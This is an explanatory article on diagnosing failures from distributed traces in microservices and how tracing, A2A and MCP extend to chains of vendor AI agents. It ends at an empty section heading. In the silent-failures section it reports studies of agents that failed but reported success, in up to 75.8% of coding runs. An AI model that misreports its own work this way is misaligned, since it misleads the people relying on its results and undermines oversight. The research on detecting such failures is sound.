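# Root-cause analysis from distributed traces in microservices, and what carries over to chains of vendor AI agents

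## Services, traces and chains of agents

Root-cause analysis means finding out why a system failed. In large software applications it often starts from distributed traces, which record the path each request took through the programs that helped answer it. Google, Meta and Alibaba all keep such traces, and researchers have built many methods that use them to identify the faulty program automatically. Chains of AI agents now pose a similar problem. One agent hands work to another, sometimes one run by a different company, and when the result is wrong, somebody has to find out where the error arose. The older methods may not help, because they depend on properties that software services mostly have but an outside company's agent may lack.

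A microservice is a small program that does one job in a larger application, such as checking a password or looking up a price, and that other programs call over a network. A team can develop and update its own service without knowing much about the rest (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024, *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*). Applications built this way can grow very large. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted 64,751 microservices in two weeks of data that Alibaba collected in 2022. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) found 18,500 active services at Meta on a single day, running as more than 12 million copies.

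### One request through five services

A much smaller case shows the difficulty. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), which describes Google's tracing system, gives the example of a user's request that arrives at a front-end service, A. A calls two other services, B and C. B can reply at once, but C needs work from D and E first. A replies to the user only after C has replied.

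The user experiences only the total wait. Suppose it is 900 milliseconds instead of the usual 200. Any of the five services, or the network between them, may have caused the delay, and the total doesn't show which. Sigelman and colleagues give three reasons why an engineer at Google could not simply guess. New services appear from week to week, so the engineer may not know which ones took part. A different team maintains each service, and nobody is an expert on the internals of all of them. Services also share machines and storage with other applications, so E may be slow because of load unrelated to this request.

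Engineers use two main kinds of measurement, metrics and spans. A metric is a number sampled over time, such as a service's processor use or response time. Metrics can show that E's processor was busy at 10:04, but not which requests this affected. To find those requests, an engineer needs spans, each of which records one unit of work. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a guide from the open-source project that supplies common tools for recording spans, lists a span's contents as a name, the identifier of the parent span, start and end times, a status and other details. All the spans produced for one original request share an identifier and together form a trace. Instrumentation is the code that makes a program emit spans or other measurements.

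In the five-service case, the spans form a tree with A at the root, B and C beneath it, and D and E beneath C. If C's span lasts 850 milliseconds and E's span covers 790 of them, C spent most of its time waiting for E, and the delay lies in E or between C and E. Naming the component where the fault lies is called localization.

### Faults, failures and three questions

Engineers distinguish between faults and failures. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. It is caused by an error, which is a wrong state somewhere in the system, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of that error. Many errors never lead to a failure, and a fault can lie dormant for a long time. In a microservice application,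 the fault might be an overloaded processor or a congested network, and the failure is the late, wrong or missing reply.

The word "adjudged" matters because calling something a fault is partly a judgment, which people can dispute. Avižienis and colleagues say a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification itself was inadequate. Somebody then has to decide whether to blame the program or the people who wrote the specification.

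Failures also spread. If E is slow, then C is slow, and so is A, and soon many metrics look abnormal at once. Pham and colleagues cite reports that engineers without an automated tool could need at least several hours to find the root cause.

An engineer in this position really has three questions:

- Where did the request go?
- Which component was at fault?
- Why did that component misbehave?

A complete trace shows where the request went, but engineers have to infer from it which component was at fault. That was easy with E and gets much harder when hundreds of services slow down together. The trace may not show why E was slow, in which case somebody has to examine E's code, its logs or the machine it runs on. Within one company, that usually means contacting another team. Sigelman and colleagues report that data from their own system often narrows an investigation enough for engineers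 to apply other tools locally.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

An AI agent here means a large language model inside a program that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. One of those tools may be another agent. Reid and colleagues expect exchanges between agents to cross company boundaries increasingly often, and they consider this a change in kind because no organisation then controls the whole system.

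A hop is a handover of work from a caller to a callee, which may be a service or an agent. A callee run by another company is a vendor agent, and the caller has access only to what it sent and what came back. The caller can still log the inputs, outputs, times and status codes without the vendor's help, and this log is the boundary record. It does not contain the documents the agent read, the tools it used, or the name of any other company to which it passed the job.

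This kind of hop is opaque, often by design. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, note that A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents, does not require an agent to expose its plans, tools or prompts. They say this suits companies that want to cooperate while keeping their methods private, but makes it harder to debug failures and assign liability. Service E was in a way closed to A's engineers too, but it emitted spans and its team worked for the same employer.

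### The wrong part

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent as its purchasing assistant, and an employee needs a replacement seal for a pump. The assistant gets a part number from vendor X's research agent and passes it to vendor Y's ordering agent, which places the order and calls an ordinary payment service. A few days later the wrong seal arrives, although every call returned a success code and every response time was normal.

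As a trace, this would look much like the five-service case with one box missing. The assistant would be at the root, with X and Y beneath it and the payment service beneath Y. No line would join X to Y, because neither called the other, so the tree would omit the important fact that X's answer became Y's input. Microservice traces can have the same gap. Huye and colleagues explain that Meta's traces record which service called which, but not whether one of two sibling calls depended on the other.

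Several faults could put the same wrong seal in the box. X's agent may have read an old catalogue. The assistant may have described the pump badly, or changed a digit when it passed on the part number. Y's agent may have received the right number and ordered a substitute. Or the employee may have named the wrong pump, in which case all the software worked correctly.

*BLADE* (2026), a paper on finding the source of errors among cooperating agents, separates the step that introduces an error from the steps that pass it on. In its example, one agent misreads an earlier result about presidents as "Honolulu and Quincy", and the mistake carries through to the final answer. By that standard, Y introduced no error if it ordered exactly the number it received. An ordinary log may still make Y look like the source. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a chain of delegation in which the log shows the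 agent that made the last call but omits the agent that started the task. Here, the payment service's log would show Y but not X or the assistant.

The manufacturer's monitoring would never raise an alarm. Ordinary services can also fail without one. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to the cart when the customer clicks on them. *FailureAtlas* (2026) traces the problem to the way monitoring tools define success. They count a reply to a web request as a success if it arrives in time with the HTTP code 200 ("OK"), whatever it contains. Span statuses have the same limit, since the default value means only that the operation finished without an error.

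Silent failures may well be the most common kind among agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines a silent failure as a task left incomplete with no exception, no error code and no spike in response time. The wrong seal is a closely related case, in which the task looks complete. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and classed about 75% of the failures as silent, meaning that the output looked plausible and only inspection showed that it was unusable. Wrong facts or entities, a category that would include a wrong part number, made up about 28% of all failures. The models were mostly small and cheap, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

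Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents that had failed reported success anyway. In simulated customer service, this happened in 45% of failed airline tasks, 47% of failed retail tasks and 3% of failed telecom tasks. Among coding agents that recorded an explicit verdict on their own failed runs, the figure was 75.8%, but that sample excludes runs that stopped without a verdict. In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could check the state of the system independently, much as the person who opens the box can check the order in the purchasing case. Advani does not claim to have shown that this check caused the lower rate, since only one of the domains had it.

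### Five properties

Methods for diagnosing microservices rely on some or all of the following:

1. The component emits records of its own work.
2. Its failures show in a number or a status code.
3. Many comparable requests exist, so that engineers can set a bad one against good ones.
4. Engineers know the dependency structure, meaning which component calls or otherwise affects which.
5. Somebody can repeat the run.

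Real services meet the five conditions only in part. The shop with the wrong shoes violates the second, and there are measurements for most of the others.

Records go missing even inside one company. At Meta, Huye and colleagues found call paths cut short by limits on data volume, dropped records and services without instrumentation. In one workload, which ranks items such as posts in a feed, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended at a service known only from its caller's record, which is also how the manufacturer knows X. Most traces of that workload never went that deep, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. For the call records that Alibaba has published, the DOCC Lab at Tufts University reports that discarding inconsistent traces leaves about 58% of the 2021 set and 86% of the 2022 set. Winchester and colleagues suspect that some of the gaps may come from how Alibaba prepared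 the data for release, in which case its own engineers would have more complete records.

Methods that learn what is normal from past traffic have almost no data for some services. Alibaba's services made 97 billion calls in the two weeks, but the busiest 1% received 87% of them, and 21% received fewer than ten each. Requests of the same type also differ in the services they involve, and Winchester and colleagues counted more than 79 million distinct sets of calls.

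The dependency structure keeps changing. Over 22 months, Meta's engineers deployed 180,000 new service names and retired about 90% of them, though a single platform for hosting machine-learning models accounts for most of this turnover. A dependency map built from accumulated calls can also mislead. One Alibaba service ranked 26th by the number of services that called it over two weeks, but 4,809th by the average number that called it per minute. Services can also affect each other without any call between them. Alibaba's host machines each ran 15 service instances on average, and a fault in one instance can slow other instances on the same machine by using up shared resources.

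Unusual behaviour in a distributed system is often difficult or impossible to reproduce, so Sigelman and colleagues kept Google's tracing on at all times. Agents add causes of variation. Ma and colleagues list several: the model can give different outputs for the same input, tools can return different results, agents choose their steps during the run, and automatic retries change its course. They ran each system at least 20 times and compared the runs in pairs. To measure whether the same agents called one another, they divided the number of links that two runs shared by the number that occurred in either. The average was 0.86, where 1 means identical. To compare the order of the calls, they divided the length of the longest sequence common to both runs by the length of the longer run, and the average was 0.65. So a second run will probably involve the same agents, but often not in the same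 order. In the purchasing case, repeating the run would also buy a second seal unless somebody stopped it before the payment.

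## Recording the path of a request through instrumented services

Dapper, Google's tracing system, gives a traced request an identifier when it arrives and sends that identifier along with every call the request causes. Each program logs its own part of the work under the identifier, and a central database collects the logs. The scheme breaks wherever a program fails to pass the identifier on. Much of Dapper's design is therefore meant to make thousands of programs pass it on without their programmers having to think about it.

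### How Dapper builds a trace

In the five-service example, A calls B and C, and C calls D and E. When the user's request reaches A, Dapper's code creates a trace identifier and a first span, the root. Every later span carries the same trace identifier, a span identifier of its own, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that caused it. Real identifiers are 64-bit numbers, long enough that two are very unlikely to coincide. With small numbers instead, the records would look like this:

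| Service | Trace | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | none |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 3 |

A program can take these rows in any order and rebuild the tree by looking up each span's parent. Nobody has to know beforehand which services will take part.

The numbers have to travel with the work, and Sigelman and colleagues describe three points at which Dapper's code passes them on:

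- Inside a program, work runs in threads, each a separate sequence of instructions. While a thread works on a traced request, Dapper keeps the trace context (the trace and span identifiers) in storage that belongs to that thread.
- A program may postpone a task and leave it for another thread. Dapper then stores the context with the task and restores it when the task starts.
- Nearly all of Google's programs call one another through the same library for remote procedure calls, which are calls from one program to another over the network. That library sends the identifiers with each call.

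When C calls E, the library on C's side reads trace ID 7 and span ID 3 from the thread's storage. It opens span 5 as a child of span 3 and sends trace ID 7 and span ID 5 with the call. The library on E's side logs its own times under span 5, so the span holds timestamps from both machines.

Those two machines have separate clocks. Suppose C's clock shows that the request left at 40 milliseconds and the reply arrived at 840, while E's clock shows that the request arrived at 20 and the reply left at 810. E appears to have received the request before C sent it, so the clocks must disagree. Dapper's analysis tools rely on the fact that a message always leaves before it arrives. E's clock must be at least 20 milliseconds behind C's, or the request would have arrived before it left, and at most 30 behind, or the reply would have. The tools can therefore place E's 790 milliseconds of work on C's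 timeline to within 10 milliseconds, the total time the two messages spent on the network.

Each program writes its spans to a file on its own machine. A background program collects the files and sends the spans to a central database, where each trace is stored as one row. The median delay was under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% of the data could take many hours to arrive.

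Dapper could instead have sent the spans back to the caller inside the replies. Sigelman and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, large traces at Google often had thousands of spans, while the replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span, a thousand spans would add more than 400 kilobytes to such a reply. Second, some programs answer their caller before the programs they called have finished, so the reply would lack the last spans. Because Dapper collects spans separately, C never receives E's spans, though this hardly mattered inside Google. Only the operator of the central database has both C's and E's spans.

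### Why it worked at Google

The core of Dapper's instrumentation was less than 1,000 lines of code in C++ and less than 800 in Java. It was this small because almost every program at Google used the same few libraries for threads, postponed tasks and remote calls. Once the Dapper team had changed those libraries, older programs only needed recompiling. Methods that infer the path from message times alone don't require recompiling, but they need more data to be accurate.

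Sigelman and colleagues decided early on not to rely on application programmers' cooperation, because a tracing system that relies on it "becomes extremely fragile". They report that, out of thousands of applications, 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed some manual work to pass the context on. Dapper could not trace a very small number of other programs at all, because they communicated in ways it did not cover, such as raw network connections. The count of 73 is probably a minimum, since it includes only applications where somebody had noticed the problem.

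Google also had authority over the whole system. Teams could switch tracing off for their own services, and a few did, mostly because they worried about the overhead. The Dapper team occasionally audited for such changes. In every case up to 2010, measurement showed that the overhead was immaterial, and tracing was switched back on. Sigelman and colleagues call the uniformity of Google's systems "somewhat unusual" and present their design as a set of sufficient conditions for this kind of tracing. Most companies run a mix of languages, purchased software and outside services, and have no common library to change.

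### One header for many tracing systems

For a long time each tracing product passed identifiers in its own format, so a trace broke wherever a request moved from one product's territory to another's. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, responded with a common format. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header, which is a labelled line that accompanies a web request. Its name is traceparent, and one example from the standard has this value:

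`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The hyphens separate four fields, all written in hexadecimal digits:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole trace; the same at every hop |
| Parent identifier | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The caller's current span; new at every hop |
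| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request |

In the standard's example, a client that uses a tracing product called Congo sends this header to a server that uses another, called Rojo. When the server calls another service, Rojo keeps the trace identifier and changes the parent identifier to `00f067aa0ba902b7`, which identifies the server's operation. The next service uses Congo again and changes the parent identifier to `b9c7c989f97918e1`. A second header, tracestate, lists the products' entries, with the newest on the left. Congo can use this list to find its own last position in the chain, even without Rojo's records.

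The header contains only identifiers and flags, not names, times or results, and W3C forbids companies to put personal information in it. The spans go to whatever database each tracing product uses. Two companies can therefore use the same trace identifier while each has only its own part of the trace.

W3C treats the flag as a recommendation to the receiver, because the caller may have a bug or bad intentions, or the receiver may be too busy to record the request. If a public service had to obey the flag, a stranger could set it on every request and overload the service with tracing work or run up its bill. For privacy, a service may also discard the incoming identifier and start a new trace, although W3C asks companies to do this as little as possible. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists an update to the standard that would let replies carry context information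 too, mainly so that web browsers can read it.

OpenTelemetry supplies code in many programming languages that lets programs use a common format for trace context. According to OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, instrumentation libraries usually pass the context on automatically, using the W3C headers by default. The receiving service opens a new span and records the caller's span as its parent, so the caller and receiver have separate spans, whereas in Dapper they shared one. The project also provides the Collector, a program that receives the resulting data and forwards it to an analysis tool.

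Before OpenTelemetry, according to the project, customers faced severe vendor lock-in. Each vendor had its own instrumentation libraries, so a customer who changed vendors had to replace the libraries in its code. OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus tried to solve this separately before merging into OpenTelemetry in May 2019. Benjamin Sigelman, first author of the Dapper paper, was one of OpenTelemetry's founders.

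By 2026 OpenTelemetry had become the usual choice. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, moved it to its highest level of maturity on May 21, 2026. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (CNCF, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry has more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies and is the second most actively developed of more than 240 projects, behind Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Its JavaScript package had more than 1.36 billion downloads in a year, but automated builds fetch such packages repeatedly, so this is evidence of heavy use and not a measure of how many companies use it. OpenTelemetry's support for traces, metrics and logs is past the trial stage, while its naming conventions for AI agents are still emerging.

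### Recording one request in a thousand

Tracing takes time, and even small delays matter on a busy service. Sigelman and colleagues measured the effect on a group of Google's web-search machines at different sampling rates (the share of requests that Dapper records). The first two columns below give their results, and the last two follow from simple arithmetic.

| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time | Traces left by a pattern that occurs 10,000 times | Chance of catching a single event |
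|---|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% | 2,500 | 25% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.1% | 1,250 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | 625 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | about 10 | 0.1% |

The measurement error was 2.5%, so the bottom two rows show no measurable slowdown. Google's first production version used the rate in the last row.

Whether that is enough depends on how often a problem occurs. If Dapper records each request with probability *p*, the chance that *n* occurrences leave at least one trace is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,024, a fault that affects 100 requests has about a 9% chance of appearing in any trace. That chance reaches 50% at about 710 requests and exceeds 99.99% at 10,000. Sigelman and colleagues argue that on a very busy service anything notable will happen thousands of times, so a low rate does little harm. Services with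 perhaps dozens of requests per second can trace every one. Google was therefore moving to adaptive sampling, which targets a fixed number of traces per unit of time and so records a larger share of requests when traffic is light.

The services have to agree on which requests to record. If five services each chose 1 in 1,024 requests independently at random, all five would record the same request only about once in 10¹⁵ requests. A caller can avoid this by passing on its decision in the W3C header's flag. Even after sampling, Google's services produced more than a terabyte of trace data per day, more than the Dapper team could store. Dapper's collection system therefore converts each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a span only if that number is below a threshold. Since all the spans of a trace share an identifier, the system keeps or drops the trace as a whole. Traces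 still take up a lot of storage. Meta's 30-day archive held 13.1 petabytes in 2022, according to Huye and colleagues.

Dapper uses a form of head sampling, in which the system decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts, before anyone can know whether it will fail. In tail sampling, the system decides after the spans are complete, so it can keep every trace that contains an error, every slow one, or a larger share of those from a newly released service. According to OpenTelemetry, larger systems that have to sample almost always need tail sampling, but it is difficult to run. Some machine has to hold each request's spans until the last one arrives, and the services have to produce spans for every request, so tail sampling loses part of the saving shown in the table.

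Neither kind of sampling helps much with silent failures. In the purchasing case, a tail-sampling rule that keeps errors and slow requests would discard the trace of the wrong seal, because every call succeeded in normal time. The box arrives days later, long after the trace has been discarded. The practical remedy is to sample at a higher rate, as Sigelman and colleagues recommend for low-traffic services. A manufacturer that places a few hundred orders a day can keep all of its traces.

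### What a Dapper trace leaves out

Dapper was good at finding delays. Sigelman and colleagues write that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a search was slow. Traces showed that most slow searches were delayed by network trouble on the critical path, the chain of calls that determines the total time. A team rebuilding the system that reviews advertisements found that its programs were sending some queries to the main database when a copy that used fewer resources would have done. Dapper also helped with faults, but its designers say it was generally more useful for performance.

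One reason is that it did not record the content of requests or replies, because that content might include private information that the engineers had no right to see. A span does include the name of the procedure that the caller used. Programmers could also add their own notes, and 90% of traces had at least one. A trace of the purchasing case in this style would show that the assistant called Y's agent and how long the call took, but not the part number, unless a programmer had chosen to record it.

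Batching is another weak point. A program may collect several requests and handle them together, for example to write to disk once instead of ten times. Dapper allows only one trace identifier per span, so one request appears responsible for the whole batch.

Queues can mislead an engineer too. A request may be slow only because it waited behind others, and if that happened at E, the engineer could spend a long time looking for a defect in E's code. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that programs record the length of their queues in the trace, or that engineers sample two requests that overlap in time and compare them. Both remedies need information from inside the service or from other requests that passed through it.

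### Gaps in other companies' traces

At Meta, part of the loss comes from the sampling rules. Any service can have its own rule, so a trace may begin deep inside the application and omit the services that handled the request earlier. A branch may also end where another service's rule stops the recording. Timing can cut a trace short too, because Meta's software assembles each trace as the records arrive and analyses what it has once they stop arriving for long enough. This presumably affects requests with one very slow step more than fast ones, and engineers are more likely to want the slow ones.

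Huye and colleagues tried to identify what lay beyond the points where call paths ended early. They succeeded only where the missing service was a known database, and could not recover most of the paths. Alibaba's public data is easier to repair. DOCC Lab's *Characterizing Microservice Architectures* describes Casper, a method for repairing inconsistent traces that raises the usable share from 58% to 84% for the 2021 set and from 86% to 99% for the 2022 set.

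Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at TikTok, report the newest measurement of context loss inside services in *Backstitch*. They studied the services behind a major short-video platform. The company has shared libraries that pass context on automatically, much as Google did, but in July 2025 they classified 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) as losing context in at least one place.

A queue is a typical place for a trace to break. One part of a program queues a task with the data it needs but without the trace context. When a worker picks up the task and calls another service, the tracing library finds no context and starts a new trace. The user still gets the right answer and all the functional tests pass, but the original trace stops at the queue and the rest of the work appears as a separate request. A diagnosis that starts from the user's request will miss the second trace,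 because nothing in the first shows that it exists.

Such a call may also be legitimate, because programs start some work on their own, such as hourly maintenance. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that had no visible parent. Only 15.6% were parts of a user's request that had lost their context, while 53.3% had no user request behind them or had been detached on purpose. The rest came from configuration problems and helper programs with no service identity of their own. The 59.4% figure is based largely on the same ambiguous sign, so it may well be too high.

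Copying the context everywhere would create new errors. At this company, as at many others, the context also carries instructions such as a deadline, so a retry that inherited an expired deadline would stop immediately. A batch that serves several requests has no single parent, a problem Google's engineers had met 16 years earlier. The right repair therefore differs from place to place, and an engineer took a median of 90 minutes to repair one break by hand.

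Dang and colleagues built a system around an AI coding agent to do this work. It replays traffic in a test environment to check whether a suspicious call depends on a user's request, searches the source code for the place where the context disappears, and proposes a change. Over the 112 days to August 18, 2026, the share of monitored calls with a break fell from 20.1% to 8.6%, excluding known exceptions. Each repair required access to the source code and its owners' consent. The owners approved 96 of the 114 changes they reviewed.

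## Carrying the trace into another company's agent

The engineers who used Backstitch could read a service's source code and ask its owners to approve a repair. A company that calls a vendor's agent has no access to the agent's code, so it can't propose such repairs or use Google's method of changing a shared library. Engineers writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts several of the protocols that agents use to communicate, wrote that "You can't import a stranger's agent". The caller can only send a request, and how far its trace extends beyond that point depends on the vendor.

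### The caller's own spans

In the purchasing case, the manufacturer runs the assistant, so it can record everything the assistant does up to the moment a request leaves for X. OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming these records, so that different analysis tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes three operations that matter here:

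- `create_agent` is the setting up of an agent, usually on a remote service.
- `invoke_agent` is a request to an agent to do some work.
- `execute_tool` is one use of a tool, such as a database query.

With these names, the manufacturer's trace of the purchase might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent` | The assistant handles the employee's request |
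| 2 | 1 | `chat` | The assistant's language model plans the purchase |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` | The assistant looks up the pump in a maintenance database |
| 4 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | The assistant asks X's agent for a part number |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | The assistant asks Y's agent to place the order |

Each span also has a kind. Spans 4 and 5 should have the kind CLIENT, which means that the agent runs outside the caller's program. The manufacturer can't add any spans beneath span 4. If an agent runs inside the caller's program, its span may have the kind INTERNAL instead, and the caller can usually add further spans beneath it.

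Span 4 contains some details about X. OpenTelemetry requires the names of the operation and the AI provider, plus an error type if the call failed. The span should also include the agent's name, identifier and version if the caller knows them. The provider's name may be wrong, because many companies offer their models through an interface OpenAI designed, and the caller's software may not be able to identify whose model produced the response.

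By default, the span does not contain the question or the answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording messages opt-in and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. With the default settings, the manufacturer's trace might show that X's agent took 40 seconds and succeeded, but not which part number it returned, which is what an engineer investigating the wrong seal most needs. The manufacturer therefore has to turn on content recording, or keep a separate log, before anything goes wrong. It could limit the privacy risk by keeping the part number and filtering out the rest, which the conventions allow.

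When content capture is on, span 4 records the input, output, duration and status at the boundary with X. Unless X helps, the manufacturer has no other record of X's work.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the whole set as "Development". *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026), a paper on tracking the cost of AI agents, reports the same status in November 2026, after the conventions had moved to their own repository. General fields, such as the error type and the server's address, are already stable. OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing instrumentation to keep their current version of the conventions as the default and offer the newest as an option, so two programs may describe the same call with different field names. Some tools also use older naming schemes, which Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on agent traffic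 in Kubernetes, proposes translating into OpenTelemetry's names before analysis. Mismatched names are a nuisance for engineers, but they can fix them without the vendor's help.

### What the vendor has to do

X's spans can appear beneath span 4 only if four conditions hold:

1. The assistant sends its trace context with the request.
2. X's server reads the context and opens its first span as a child of span 4.
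3. X's agent emits spans for its own model calls and tools.
4. X puts those spans in a database that the manufacturer can read.

Passing the context is fairly easy. Agents that use A2A, the protocol for delegating work, usually communicate over HTTP, so the W3C header can travel with the request. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents*, a guide to one agent framework, describes how the caller and the remote agent can share a single trace identifier. Openlayer, which makes a monitoring product, says they also share one when they use A2A's standard Python and JavaScript software kits with OpenTelemetry.

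Sharing the spans is harder. Openlayer shows a single trace when both agents send their data to Openlayer. A company that runs both agents can arrange this in an afternoon. But X may have thousands of customers with different monitoring products, and it would have to separate out each customer's spans and send them to that customer's product.

Developers also disagree about where to put the trace context. AG2 uses the HTTP header, while Splunk uses the metadata of the A2A message. Aion's own A2A extension sends the context only from caller to vendor. Aion advises servers not to return trace data with their replies and expects engineers to match up the records in a shared database. If the manufacturer's software wrote the context only into the message and X's server read only the header, the trace would stop at the boundary even though both companies had tracing on.

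Two companies could check whether a message changed between their agents without revealing how the agents work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a "send" span and a "receive" span for each message between agents. Both spans can include the message's identifier and its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. If X and the manufacturer each stored the hash of X's answer, they could later confirm that the answer, including the part number, arrived exactly as X sent it. Matching hashes wouldn't show that the part number was right. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the tool on agent systems they ran themselves, so using it between companies is an extrapolation. A bare part number would also need extra protection, since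 an outsider could hash every number in a catalogue and look for a match.

The manufacturer's view of X depends on how far X cooperates:

| What X does | What the manufacturer gets |
|---|---|
| Ignores the trace context | Span 4 alone |
| Joins the trace but keeps its spans private | Span 4 and an identifier that X's staff can search for |
| Returns a list of steps with its answer | Span 4 and the list |
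| Shares its spans | Span 4 and whatever X chose to record beneath it |

Joining the trace privately is useful because an engineer at the manufacturer can quote the trace identifier in a support request. X's engineers can then find the exact run, if they still have the records and are willing to look.

### What A2A and MCP require

A2A is the closest thing the manufacturer, X and Y have to a common contract. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the text of version 1.0 was finalised on March 12, 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17.

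The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a remote agent to publish an agent card, a machine-readable description that must include the agent's name, version, skills, web address and accepted formats. The name of the company that runs the agent is optional.

When the assistant sends a request, X's server may answer at once or create a task, which has an identifier and a state. A task is "submitted" and then "working", and it may pause if the agent needs more input or authorisation. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". X should deliver its results as artifacts, which can be text, files or structured data.

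In the purchasing case, the manufacturer would receive a task in the state "completed" and an artifact containing the wrong part number. The specification defines "completed" as finished successfully, but X's side assigns the state. If X's agent does not detect the error, the wrong answer therefore gets the same state as a correct one.

A2A lets X withhold nearly everything else, a principle the specification calls opaque execution. The required fields don't cover the catalogue X's agent read, the model it used or any other agent it passed the job to.

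A task may include a history of the messages exchanged, but this is weak evidence. X's agent decides which messages to keep, and the specification warns callers not to rely on the history for important ones. A caller that loses its connection may also miss progress messages permanently. X may delete a finished task, and later requests for it then return a "task not found" error. Since the wrong seal arrives days after the order, the manufacturer should save the task identifier, the artifact and all messages as they come in.

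A2A also has a context identifier, which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation with one agent and has little to do with trace context. The agent's server may create the identifier and may reject one that the caller supplies, so the purchase would probably have unrelated context identifiers at X and Y.

A2A recommends passing trace context but does not require it. The specification defines two standard request parameters, one for the protocol version and one for extensions. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* says that callers and servers "SHOULD" take part in distributed tracing and pass the context in HTTP headers. In technical standards, "SHOULD" allows exceptions, unlike "MUST", so X can follow the protocol and still ignore every trace header it receives. A later version of the guide, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, gives the same advice.

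Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that returns a log of the agent's steps, each a call to a tool or to another agent. If X's agent passed the job to a third company's agent, Z, and Z also supported the extension, Z's steps could appear inside X's. If Z did not support it, the log would show the call to Z but none of Z's steps. Even that would be useful in the case of the wrong seal, because the manufacturer would learn that Z existed.

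The rules for extensions favour the vendor. X can make an extension mandatory and reject callers that don't support it. The manufacturer can't impose an extension on X in the same way, so if it wants a log of steps, it has to ask for one, require one in its contract or find a vendor whose agent card offers one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that production use will need fuller telemetry and audit trails than A2A currently guarantees. They list how to diagnose failures that task states cannot explain among the protocol's open questions.

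The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data, treats tracing in much the same way. MCP can run between two programs on one machine, where there may be no HTTP headers, so its developers chose to put the trace context in a message field called `_meta`. Their proposal specifies the names and format to use when software passes the trace context on, but doesn't require any software to do so. Agent Client Protocol (2025), a related project, lists tools for C#, Python, TypeScript and Go that already pass it on.

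If X's agent searches its catalogue through MCP, X can trace the search in detail, but the manufacturer still sees only span 4. MCP helps the manufacturer directly when its own assistant uses a tool, provided the tool's operator emits spans and shares them.

### Why a vendor may keep its records private

X has legitimate reasons to withhold its spans. A full trace would contain the instructions X wrote for its agent, the tools the agent can use and the order in which it uses them. These details may be most of what X sells, and they could help an attacker find a weak point. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording system instructions and tool definitions opt-in, even for companies that trace only their own agents.

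X also has to protect its other customers. Its agent may share memory across customers or batch their requests, so a careless export could reveal a competitor's purchasing plans to the manufacturer. A2A requires a server to return only the tasks a caller has permission to see, and not to reveal that others exist.

These reasons apply more to the content of spans than to the spans themselves. X could share the names and times of its steps, or the date of the catalogue it read, without revealing its instructions. But each disclosure takes work and carries some risk, and the protocol doesn't require it.

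For years, companies have similarly used other firms' web services to take payments, send text messages or calculate delivery routes, and they rarely see inside them. In the purchasing case, for example, the payment service returns a status code and a transaction number, and the manufacturer's engineers manage well enough without its spans.

They can do so because a payment has an exact definition, which is that a certain amount should move from one account to another. The bank statement is also a second record that the payment company does not control. But the manufacturer's request to X, "Find the right seal for this pump", has no definition that a program can check automatically, and there is no comparable record of which catalogue X's agent read.

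### Delegation records and independent observation

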